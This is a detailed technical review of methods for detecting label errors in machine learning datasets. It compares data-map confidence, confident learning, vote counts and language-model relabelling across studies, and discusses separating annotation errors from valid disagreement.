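Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) made the broadest comparison in *Annotation Error Detection*, reimplementing 18 detectors and running them on nine English datasets. They changed 5% of the labels at random in three of the datasets. Five others contained human errors that other people later corrected. In the last, a set of tweets known as Plank, a label counts as wrong if two annotators disagreed about it.

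The table compares two ways of scoring a label, data-map confidence and the out-of-fold probability of the given label. The second takes ten training runs here, each on 90% of the data. Both columns show average precision, which would be about the label error rate for a random ranking.

| Dataset | What has a label | Source of the errors | Error rate | Data-map confidence | Out-of-fold probability |
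|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | travel enquiries | random flips | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GUM | words, by part of speech | random flips | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | random flips | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Companies | phrases, by their role in the text | crowd workers | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Forex | phrases, by their role in the text | crowd workers | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
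| Flights | phrases, by their role in the text | crowd workers | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Plank | words in tweets, by part of speech | annotators who disagree | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| IMDb | film reviews | real, later checked | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| CoNLL-2003 | names in news articles | real, later corrected | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Data-map confidence found random flips almost perfectly in ATIS and GUM, but did much worse on most human errors. It beat the out-of-fold probability on only two datasets, ATIS and SST, both with random flips. The out-of-fold probability was better on all six datasets with human errors or disagreements, though sometimes only slightly.

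Random flips can also be hard to find, as they were in SST. Klie and colleagues flipped labels anywhere in the dataset, including those of sentences whose sentiment is difficult to judge, so this was a stricter test than the one on WinoGrande.

The failure on IMDb is less severe than the raw scores suggest. Only 2% of its labels count as wrong, so 0.25 is about 12 times what a random ranking would score, compared with ten times on SST and only three times on CoNLL-2003.

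The clearest evidence is in the appendix, where Klie and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the labels in the corrected version of CoNLL-2003 to choose settings for their detectors. The real errors in the corpus make up nearly the same share.

| Score | Average precision, random flips | Average precision, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Data-map confidence | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Out-of-fold probability | 0.88 | 0.17 |
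| Uneven labelling of the same words | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The type of error therefore matters far more than the choice of detector. As Klie and colleagues suggest, a detector's score on flipped labels is best treated as an upper limit on its performance.

### Why real errors escape

CoNLL-2003 labels each name in a set of news articles as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Some of its errors are plain mistakes, such as the city of Durban labelled as a person. Others are inconsistencies, where annotators labelled the same kind of name differently. "Fiorentina", meaning the football club, is labelled as an organisation, but "Japan", meaning the national football team, is labelled as a location.

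Suppose a corpus refers to national teams by country name 40 times, and annotators wrongly labelled 24 of these mentions as locations. A model that has learned this pattern gives the wrong labels a confidence of about 0.6 and the correct ones about 0.4, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest confidence sees the correct labels first. Random flips form no such pattern because they are scattered over different words and classes.

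Klie and colleagues sorted 293 corrections in CoNLL-2003 by how many of 16 detectors caught them. At least half of the detectors caught the easy errors, at least four caught the medium ones, and fewer than four caught the hard ones. Half of the 50 easy errors were inconsistencies, compared with about three quarters of the 165 hard ones. The next table gives the percentage of errors that each of three detectors caught when the reviewer reads the top 10% of its list. Label entropy measures how evenly the labels of one word are split, without using the model.

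| Type of error | Data-map confidence | Out-of-fold probability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistakes, easy | 66 | 100 | 29 |
| Plain mistakes, medium | 31 | 94 | 0 |
| Plain mistakes, hard | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistencies, easy | 55 | 100 | 55 |
| Inconsistencies, medium | 23 | 36 | 63 |
| Inconsistencies, hard | 5 | 0 | 4 |

On inconsistencies of medium difficulty, the simple word count was better than either model-based score. It relies on the same word appearing with different labels, and it works if the correct label is the more common one. It cannot help with whole sentences or pictures, which seldom repeat exactly. Klie and colleagues suggest combining counting with model-based methods.

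Real errors also tend to fall on difficult items, which is why Sweeney (2021) declined to use flipped labels in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. When several annotators agree on the same wrong label, the item is usually hard or ambiguous, and a model is unsure about it too. The model may give both this label and the correct labels of other hard items a probability of 0.4, whereas it gives a flipped label on an easy item 0.03.

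The way researchers found the known errors also biases the results. The IMDb errors come from the 2021 audit, which checked only labels that its own detector had flagged. In CoNLL-2003, annotators corrected names that a set of 17 linear classifiers had flagged. An error that those detectors missed counts as a correct label, so a new detector loses precision by finding it. The lists of known errors also favour detectors that resemble the original ones. In Klie and colleagues' test, a version of the same 17-classifier method caught 65% of the hard plain mistakes in CoNLL-2003, and no other detector caught more than 17%. Data-map confidence may therefore find more real errors than its scores on these two datasets suggest.

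### Out-of-fold predictions and confident learning

Most detectors that use a finished model depend on out-of-fold predictions. Klie and colleagues tested such detectors without out-of-fold predictions, by training one model on all the data and using its predictions on the same data. For the simplest detector, which flags a label whenever the model predicts a different one, recall fell by 64 percentage points on IMDb and 82 on SST. Precision rose, by 78 points on IMDb, because the model had memorised nearly all the labels and its predictions differed from very few of them. Recall hardly changed on GUM, so the size of the loss depends on the dataset, and a user cannot know it in advance.

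Data-map confidence does not need out-of-fold predictions, and Klie and colleagues recommend it as a good alternative when ten training runs are too expensive.

The main alternative to the data map is confident learning, which uses out-of-fold predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed it, and Northcutt and colleagues used it in the 2021 audit. The Cleanlab software implements it. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes confident learning and area under the margin as two prominent approaches.

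The method first computes a threshold for each class, which is the models' average probability for the class over all items with that given label. In a natural language inference dataset, for example, the thresholds might be 0.85 for entailment, 0.70 for neutral and 0.88 for contradiction. An item then counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold.

| Given label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
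|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | counts as entailment, so the label is confirmed |
| entailment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | counts as contradiction, so the label is suspect |
| entailment | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | reaches no threshold, so it does not count |
| contradiction | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | counts as neutral, so the label is suspect |

In the third row, the model's top choice contradicts the given label, but its confidence is too low for the item to count. The fourth row shows why each class has its own threshold. Models are often less confident in neutral than in the other two labels, and a single threshold of 0.85 would miss this item.

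The counts go into a grid with one row for each given label and one column for each probable true label. Suppose 1,000 items are labelled entailment and 800 of them reach a threshold, 760 for entailment, 10 for neutral and 30 for contradiction. The method scales the row up to 1,000, which gives 950, 12.5 and 37.5. It therefore estimates that 50 of the entailment labels are wrong and flags about that many, starting with the items that most clearly belong to another class.

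Unlike the data map, this gives the user a stopping point as well as a ranking. However, the estimate is only as good as the models. It also assumes that the 200 items that reached no threshold have the same error rate as the rest, though they are probably harder.

In Klie and colleagues' comparison, the extra steps did not consistently improve error detection. Confident learning had a higher F1 than the simplest detector on GUM (0.80 against 0.69) but a much lower one on ATIS (0.35 against 0.81). Its harmonic mean F1 over the nine datasets was 0.39, against 0.49 for the simplest detector. The harmonic mean gives low scores more weight.

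More accurate models were usually better at detecting errors in the labels of whole texts and single words, but not of names and phrases. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, brought a statistically significant improvement in only two of the 12 combinations of method and task tested.

### Data maps against confident learning

Sweeney's thesis is the most direct comparison of the two methods on real errors. It used MultiNLI and RoBERTa-large for every method. For the data map, Sweeney trained for 12 epochs and flagged the 19,636 examples with a confidence below 0.05. For confident learning, Sweeney trained four models, each on three quarters of the data, and Cleanlab flagged 24,687 examples. A third method, a vote by ten linear classifiers, flagged 20,684.

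Sweeney then relabelled 102 flagged examples per method without seeing the given labels.

| Method | Drawn from | New label differs from the given label |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | the 500 lowest-ranked examples | 88% |
| Confident learning | Cleanlab's 500 strongest suspects | 55% |
| Vote of ten classifiers | about 14,000 examples on which all ten agreed | 9.8% |

The data map's lead over confident learning is too large to be chance. But the results come from a single annotator, and valid differences of opinion count as errors in this evaluation. Swayamdipta was also on the thesis committee. The third method was at an unfair disadvantage because its sample came from a list about 28 times as long. Its classifiers also used features from a model trained on all the labels, so their predictions were not truly out-of-fold.

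The errors suggest why the data map did so well. Of the 90 labels that Sweeney changed in the data map's sample, 33 were complete reversals between entailment and contradiction, compared with 10 of 56 in the confident learning sample. MultiNLI's crowd workers received a sentence and a label and had to write a second sentence to fit, so a worker who misread the label could easily write the opposite of what was asked. Such a mistake resembles a random flip. After 12 epochs the model still had not learned these labels, and they ended up at the bottom of the list.

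The top 500 examples are only about 2.5% of those the data map flagged, so the 88% does not apply to the other 19,000. The two methods flagged more than 11,000 of the same examples, but fewer than a fifth of their top 500 were the same. A reviewer with time for 1,000 examples could reasonably take 500 from each method.

A larger test with pictures also favoured data maps. *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images, and two datasets with errors from web labels. The paper's own method compares each picture and label with similar pictures and labels, using a model pretrained on pictures and captions from the web, and does not need a classifier trained on the dataset. The table gives AUC, for which guessing scores 50, followed by F1, both in percent.

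| Dataset | Data map | Confident learning | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 98.2 / 92.2 | 89.6 / 88.2 | 98.1 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 91.8 / 80.8 | 78.6 / 73.7 | 90.8 / 78.4 |
| miniImageNet, web errors | 85.1 / 70.6 | 59.5 / 37.7 | 90.0 / 76.9 |
| Stanford Cars, web errors | 72.2 / 50.4 | 60.7 / 39.9 | 73.1 / 51.3 |

Confident learning is at a disadvantage on AUC, which rewards a fine ranking, because in this test it only marked labels as suspect or not. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and the data map still scored higher on all four datasets. Area under the margin performed about as well as the data map. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own method on examples with known errors, which few users could do, but its scores dropped only slightly with fixed settings.

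Much of the gap between these AUC figures and the far lower average precision on IMDb comes from how common the errors are. Suppose the median wrong label outranks 95% of the correct ones. Among 5,000 CIFAR images with 2,000 wrong labels, a reviewer who reads down the ranking to that label sees 1,000 errors and 150 correct labels, a precision of 87%. Among the 24,799 IMDb reviews with 499 errors, the reviewer sees about 250 errors and 1,215 correct labels, a precision of 17%. Klie and colleagues discourage using AUC in this field for that reason. Few real datasets have 40% wrong labels, so the second case is closer to what most users will encounter.

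Data maps need labels from a fixed list, but Zhang and colleagues also tried them on four sets of captioned pictures after swapping some of the captions. The data maps had AUCs between 50 and 69, while using the pretrained model to compare each picture directly with its caption gave AUCs between 64 and 95.

### Where the model cannot judge the labels

A data map is informative only if the model learns the task. *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics* (Wenderoth, 2024) repeated the 2020 procedure on 182,822 medical exam questions with four possible answers each. After 20 epochs, RoBERTa-large reached 87.7% accuracy on its training questions but only 36% on the test questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It had scored 32% before any training on the questions.

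Wenderoth checked the 100 hardest-to-learn questions by hand and found no wrong answers. The questions come from official exams, so there may have been few errors to find, but the map would probably not have revealed them anyway. A model that learns almost nothing general fits its training questions one by one, so low confidence shows only which ones it memorised last. With five epochs instead of 20, the points on the map lay so close together that the regions were hard to tell apart. A user can easily detect a failure to generalise by checking the model's accuracy on held-out items before looking at the map.

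Label errors are even harder to detect in photographs of skin diseases. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 16,577 such photographs with 114 possible diagnoses. Medical crowd workers judged whether each photograph's diagnosis was clearly wrong, and by this standard 32% of the labels were errors. Confident learning had an AUC of 48, no better than guessing, and the best detector had 58. Of the 100 labels that each detector ranked as most suspicious, at most 35% were wrong, hardly more than in the whole dataset.

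Gröger and colleagues did not test data maps, but a data map also relies on a classifier trained on the given labels, and here nearly a third of those labels were wrong. The benchmark itself may explain part of the difficulty. Three dermatologists checked a sample of the labels, and their majority verdict matched the crowd workers' on only 67% of the sample. The workers were also told to accept a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible, so a detector was penalised for flagging such a label.

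A detector can miss label errors that follow a consistent pattern across a dataset, even when the model scores well. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents, and that the same mistakes recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels learns the mistakes and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. Out-of-fold predictions and test accuracy do not reveal the problem, because the other folds and the test set contain the same mistakes. The paper reports this problem in its own run of confident learning and concludes that people would have to review the documents to establish the error rate.

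## Telling annotation errors from valid disagreement

A reviewer working through a list of low-confidence examples should correct annotation errors but keep any label that another careful annotator would defend, perhaps adding a second label beside it. The 2020 check of flagged items counted both cases together. Because of its name, a reviewer might hope to find the disputed items in the "ambiguous" region of a data map and the errors in the bottom left corner.

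### Where disputed items appear on a data map

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested that hope on SNLI's development set, where every sentence pair has labels from five people. They trained RoBERTa-large on the training and development sets together, using the majority label as the given label, and recorded each item's confidence and variability. To measure human agreement on an item, they checked whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, breaking ties at random, and averaged the five results.

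| How the five labels split | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 0.3 on average |

A 3–2 split scores low because each annotator in the majority is compared with four others who are tied 2–2, and each annotator in the minority is outvoted 3–1.

Annotators mostly agreed on high-confidence items and often disagreed on low-confidence ones. Among items with similar confidence, variability added little information about agreement. Disputed items are therefore mostly in the low-confidence region of the map, where reviewers also look for errors. The "ambiguous" region contains items on which the model's predictions varied during training. In one hard-to-learn WinoGrande item, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, because one of them has to be at work at 10. The label is Aaron, but the researchers found Samuel equally plausible.

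The SNLI test has two limits. SNLI's makers had already dropped the most disputed development items, those without a majority label. The model was also given only the majority label, which is more reliable than the single label most datasets have.

Later work found the same relation in other datasets. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports it for three datasets of subjective judgments, again with models trained on the majority vote. Guo tested six models on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of those that all six models got wrong.

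Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Intrinsic (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the item itself. If careful people split 60 to 40 between neutral and entailment, no model can predict the next annotator's label with certainty. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from the model's limitations, and more training data or a better model would reduce it. Swayamdipta and colleagues used human agreement as a stand-in for intrinsic uncertainty, which is why they connect intrinsic uncertainty with confidence. They connect model uncertainty with variability.

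An annotation error does not require either kind of uncertainty. A model can be sure, and right, that a clear item is neutral when its given label is entailment. In the ideal case, that wrong label would have a confidence of about 0.03, while the two labels of the 60–40 item would have confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. A reviewer could then treat items with the lowest scores as errors and those with middling scores as disputes, but only if the model can recognise disputed items.

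### Why one label per item is not enough

Suppose two datasets contain sentence pairs that are usually labelled neutral. In the first, every pair is clear, but annotators choose entailment by mistake 10% of the time. In the second, annotators make no mistakes but split evenly between neutral and entailment on a fifth of the pairs.

With one label per pair, 10% of the labels in each dataset are entailment. If the text doesn't show which pairs are disputed, a model that has learned the general pattern gives entailment a probability of about 0.1 on every pair. The two data maps look the same, although every entailment label is an error in the first dataset and none is in the second. No method that uses only the texts and the single labels can tell the datasets apart.

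Four labels per pair make the difference visible.

| Annotators out of four who chose entailment | Clear pairs, 10% mistakes | A fifth of pairs disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 81.25% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.4% | 6.25% |

Random mistakes mostly produce a single dissenter, whereas valid disagreement more often produces two or more. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses only items with at least four annotators, because one dissenter among three may just have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two annotators making a random mistake might be 100 times less likely than one. The estimate assumes independent mistakes, but two people who misread the same instruction will make the same mistake.

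Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the problem in terms from survey research. Whether a label matches the truth depends on the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits and passing influences such as tiredness. A single label combines the effects of all three. Separating the item's effect from the annotator's requires several annotators per item, and separating lasting habits from passing influences requires the same person to label the item again.

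Even then, counts describe a dataset better than they describe a single label. In the second invented dataset, 5% of the pairs have one dissenter, who is right in every case. Knowing why an annotator chose a label helps in judging it.

### Judging the reasons

VariErr, the dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, includes both a second judgment and the annotators' reasons for their labels. Its 500 inference items were drawn from those in MultiNLI on which the original annotators had disagreed, so valid disagreement should be common. The four annotators, who included the paper's first author, each spent about 26 hours and together wrote 1,933 one-sentence reasons for 878 labels.

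In the second round, every annotator saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. This took each annotator another 15 hours. Annotators no longer stood by 221 of their own reasons (11%). A label counts as an error if they no longer stood by any of the reasons they had given for it, which was the case for 129 labels.

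In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and they stood by that reason in the review. A third chose entailment and a fourth chose contradiction, but both rejected their own reasons in the review. The contradiction label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it rejected the reason for it, even though two of the other three annotators accepted that reason.

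Annotators abandoned 20% of the entailment labels and 25% of the contradiction labels as errors, but only 6% of the neutral ones. Reasons for choosing neutral are easy to defend, because most premises leave something open. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the disagreement remained after the original annotators' review.

The definition depends heavily on how willing annotators are to admit a mistake. Chew and colleagues fitted statistical models to the VariErr data and found that the rate at which annotators rejected their own labels varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. They estimated that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21%, and one a standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. These figures are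 rough because the data had only four annotators.

The researchers also compared two definitions of error. If an error is any departure from the consensus label, the odds of one are nine times higher on ambiguous items, a rise from about 6% to 35% of labels. If an error is a label that its own annotator rejects, the odds are about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the others. Annotators who depart from the consensus on an ambiguous item are therefore likely to stand by their labels. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Features of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing once ambiguity was in the model. This matters for data maps, which can tell disputed items from clear ones only through the text.

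### How well detectors found the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank all 878 labels and compared each ranking with the 129 errors. The last column of the table is for a combined method described below.

| Ranking by | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.147 | 15 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.176 | 21 | 0.376 |
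| Similar loss curves (Metadata Archaeology) | 0.177 | 18 | 0.442 |
| Data-map variability | 0.223 | 23 | 0.500 |
| Data-map confidence | 0.228 | 24 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4 | 0.313 | 46 | 0.474 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 0.325 | 35 | 0.498 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 0.408 | 42 | – |
| Judgments by the other annotators | 0.465 | 47 | 0.478 |

Data-map confidence did better than chance but far worse than the human judgments. Valid disagreement was not the only difficulty. The map came from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained on only these 500 items, whereas the SNLI map came from a larger model trained on over half a million examples. GPT-4 had the advantage of being given the annotators' reasons and scoring how well each supported its label. GPT-3.5 was also given the reasons but did little better than chance.

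Of the top 100 suspects from the methods based on training dynamics, about 18 to 30 were correct labels on items with only one valid label, another 46 to 64 were valid labels on disputed items, and the rest were errors. GPT-4 and the human rankings put at most 11 undisputed correct labels in their top 100, and most of their false alarms were valid labels that other annotators had not chosen. The data map therefore confuses errors with disagreement, as expected from theory, and also flags undisputed correct labels that were hard for the model.

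The best result came from combining several labels per item with training dynamics. With four annotators, a label can have only one to four votes, so hundreds of labels tie. The combined ranking starts with labels that only one annotator chose, then those that two chose, and so on, and breaks ties by putting the label with the lowest data-map confidence first. This raised average precision from 0.408 to 0.504, above the 0.465 for the other annotators' judgments, which required the second round. The combined ranking needs several labels per item and one training run.

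Vote counts probably add so much because they measure something different from training dynamics, so one ranking can correct errors in the other. Scores from training dynamics correlated strongly with one another but hardly at all with the human rankings or GPT-4.

The size of the gain should be interpreted with some caution, however, because the votes of 100 crowd workers broke the ties almost as well as data-map confidence (0.498 against 0.504). The definition of an error also favours vote counts, which explains some of the votes' success. If each annotator independently abandoned 11% of their reasons, a label with one reason would be an error 11% of the time, and a label with two reasons about 1% of the time.

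Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) combine the same two sources of information differently in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*. To find ambiguous items, they adapt area under the margin to items with several crowd labels by averaging several such scores, with weights that depend on the item. They report improvements over existing methods on simulated data and three crowd-labelled datasets.

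### Language models as error detectors

The simplest approach is to have language models label the data again. Nahum and colleagues averaged the predictions of four models, including GPT-4, over four differently worded prompts, then had two experts check every item where the average contradicted the given label. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a stronger model might separate errors from disagreement better.

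| Dataset | Models contradict the given label | Label is wrong | Share of contradictions that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the contradictions were label errors. The experts resolved their disagreements by discussion and gave each item one of two labels, so a valid disagreement had to count as either a correct label or an error.

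*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested newer models on VariErr itself. Each model wrote its own reasons for every label it judged defensible, then scored those reasons. *EVADE* ranked the labels by the average score of their reasons. The table gives average precision for three versions of the scoring step.

| Model | Sees one reason at a time | Sees all its own reasons | Sees the reasons of all four models |
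|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.184 | 0.226 | 0.268 |

Only one of the twelve combinations beat data-map confidence, and none reached GPT-4's 0.313. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 judged reasons that people had written. The main difficulty is that the models wrote reasons too freely, which made a reason weak evidence that a label was valid. Three of the four models wrote reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators together supported an average of 1.76 per item.

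These models are from 2024, and nobody seems to have published VariErr scores for the leading models of 2026. Related tests suggest that newer models find most serious errors but still mistake valid variation for error. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 500 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, as valid, a minor error or a major error. Each model agreed with the human author on 71% to 73% of the translations.

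Together, the three models caught 93% of the major errors and, calculated from the reported figures, 97% of all errors. But they also marked about 102 of the 310 valid translations as errors, nearly all minor. The author acknowledges that telling a valid variant from a minor error is partly a matter of judgment. Only one person judged the translations, so a second expert might have agreed with the models on some of those 102.

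In Guo's image test, the models made the opposite mistake and missed errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged ImageNet labels, and a label counted as wrong if both models rejected it. On images that sets of classifiers had got wrong, 86% of the labels both models rejected were wrong according to the recent full relabelling of the dataset, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On randomly chosen images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%.

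An older human relabelling, scored the same way on the random images, was less precise than the two models, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 56%. The models did much worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older classifier had misidentified. One person checked a sample of 140 images without seeing any model's output and found 14 errors, of which the two models had caught one.

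### Using many models' answers

A training record comes from one model at many stages of training. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 finished models of very different ability, which serves a similar purpose. Their method comes from the statistics of school tests. For each item, it describes the chance that a model agrees with the given label as

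c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. On a difficult item with the right label, weak models guess and strong models agree with the label, so d is near 1. If the label is wrong, strong models agree with it less often than weak ones, and d is near 0. The program fits both versions and scores the item by how much better the second one explains the answers.

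This method separates difficult items from mislabelled ones, which data-map confidence tends to confuse. On seven collections of multiple-choice questions and preference comparisons, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, and average precision was 0.843, compared with 0.533 for counting how many models disagreed with the label. Items with no single best answer were concentrated towards the end of the list of suspects, where precision fell, as expected if strong models disagree about them.

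The scores are probably too high. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after weighing the judgments of several strong models, and the method also looks for labels that strong models reject, so a correct label that strong models wrongly reject would count as a detected error. The 0.843 is also not comparable with the VariErr scores, because the benchmarks behind it were not chosen for disagreement.

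### How much disagreement a better model can remove

If some disagreement comes from the items themselves, better language models should close only part of the gap between their labels and human ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that part in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They used four rating tasks from education, such as scoring the grammar of language learners' sentences on a four-level scale. Two graduate students who had not helped make the reference labels rated a small sample using the same instructions as the models. The students' errors served as an estimate of how ambiguous the task is.

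If people depart from the reference labels at rate h and the model at rate m, the method divides the model's errors as follows:

task part = m × h / (h + m)

model part = m − task part

The researchers apply this separately to errors of one level on the scale and to larger errors. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the model part, while the task part changed by less than one percentage point in each task. Better prompts had the same effect. They conclude that the task part limits what better models and prompts can achieve.

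The formula itself produces much of this stability. Suppose that people depart from the reference labels 20% of the time.

| Model's error rate | Task part | Model part |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the model's error rate halves from 40% to 20%, the part attributed to the task falls by only 3.3 points and the part attributed to the model falls by 16.7, whatever the reason for the improvement. The two students' own mistakes also count as ambiguity in the task. The main results use 20 items per task, so one changed rating moves a student's error rate by five points.

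*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which annotators compare replies from language models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the items, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure annotation error. In data like that, treating every disputed label as a mistake would usually be wrong.

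## What happens when flagged or ambiguous examples are removed or selected

Most people who check their labels want a more accurate model, so the relevant test for them is to change the dataset, retrain and compare the two models. Some researchers remove the examples that a detector flags as suspect, while others do the opposite, keeping the examples that the model found difficult and removing the easy ones. Suspect and difficult examples occupy much the same part of the data map, so the results of one approach are relevant to the other.

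### Training on a third of the data

Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset, kept one third, and retrained RoBERTa-large from scratch with newly tuned hyperparameters. They tested each model on held-out examples from the same dataset (in-distribution) and on a test that others had built independently or designed to mislead such models (out-of-distribution). For WinoGrande, the out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

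| Training set | WinoGrande | Outside test | SNLI | Outside test | QNLI | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Third with the lowest confidence (hard-to-learn) | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
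| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

Compared with training on all of WinoGrande, training on only the most ambiguous third lowered in-distribution accuracy by one point, while training on a random third lowered it by more than six. The ambiguous third also raised accuracy on the outside test by 1.6 points, and it beat four selection methods from earlier work on both tests. The WinoGrande figures are averages over three seeds, and the 1.6-point gain is larger than the spread between runs (0.6 points for the ambiguous third). The SNLI figures are weaker evidence because they come from the best of three runs. Selecting ambiguous examples does not save computing time, because finding them requires a training run on the whole dataset.

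The model learned well from the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande or more, but with 17% or less it performed at chance, even after restarts. Random subsets still worked until they shrank to 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples let the model learn again and beat a random subset of that size in-distribution, but on the out-of-distribution test it only matched the random subset or did worse. Replacing more of the subset lowered accuracy. The model probably needs to learn simple patterns from easy examples before it can learn from ambiguous ones.

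The advantage of ambiguous examples does not appear on every dataset. Wenderoth repeated the experiment on the medical exam questions, where training on the ambiguous third gave 33.0% accuracy, a random third 33.4% and the full training set 36.1%. On an outside test of 59 questions, the scores for the ambiguous and random thirds differed by one question. She used only one seed. The model had also hardly learned the task, so its variability scores probably carried little information about the questions.

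### Why the hardest third can help or do harm

The hard-to-learn third can work well for training even though wrong labels gather in that corner of the map, because the third is much larger than the corner. The hand check of flagged items in 2020 implies that about 31,000 SNLI examples are mislabelled or ambiguous. Even if all of them were in the lowest-confidence third, which has about 183,000 examples, they would make up only 17% of it.

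The two selected thirds must also share many examples. The dome shape of the data map implies that examples with very high confidence have low variability. If most of a dataset sits near the top of the map, selecting for low confidence and selecting for high variability both pick out much of the remainder. The examples that both selections leave out are easy, and many repeat patterns that the model has already learned.

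A smaller experiment had a very different outcome. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) trained DistilRoBERTa on subsets of SNLI, each with a third of the examples. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Subset of SNLI | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All examples | 89.8 |
| Most ambiguous third | 88.9 |
| Half easy-to-learn, half ambiguous | 88.1 |
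| Random third | 87.9 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 82.9 |
| Half easy-to-learn, half hard-to-learn | 60.0 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 58.6 |
| Equal parts of all three | 51.5 |
| Half hard-to-learn, half ambiguous | 40.2 |

The ambiguous third again beat a random third, but by only one point, and replacing half of it with easy examples did not help at this size. Every subset with a large share of hard-to-learn examples did badly. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that mislabelled examples are the cause, and found several among the hard-to-learn examples. The hard examples in the mixed subsets come from the lowest sixth or ninth of the ranking, where label errors are more frequent than in the lowest third.

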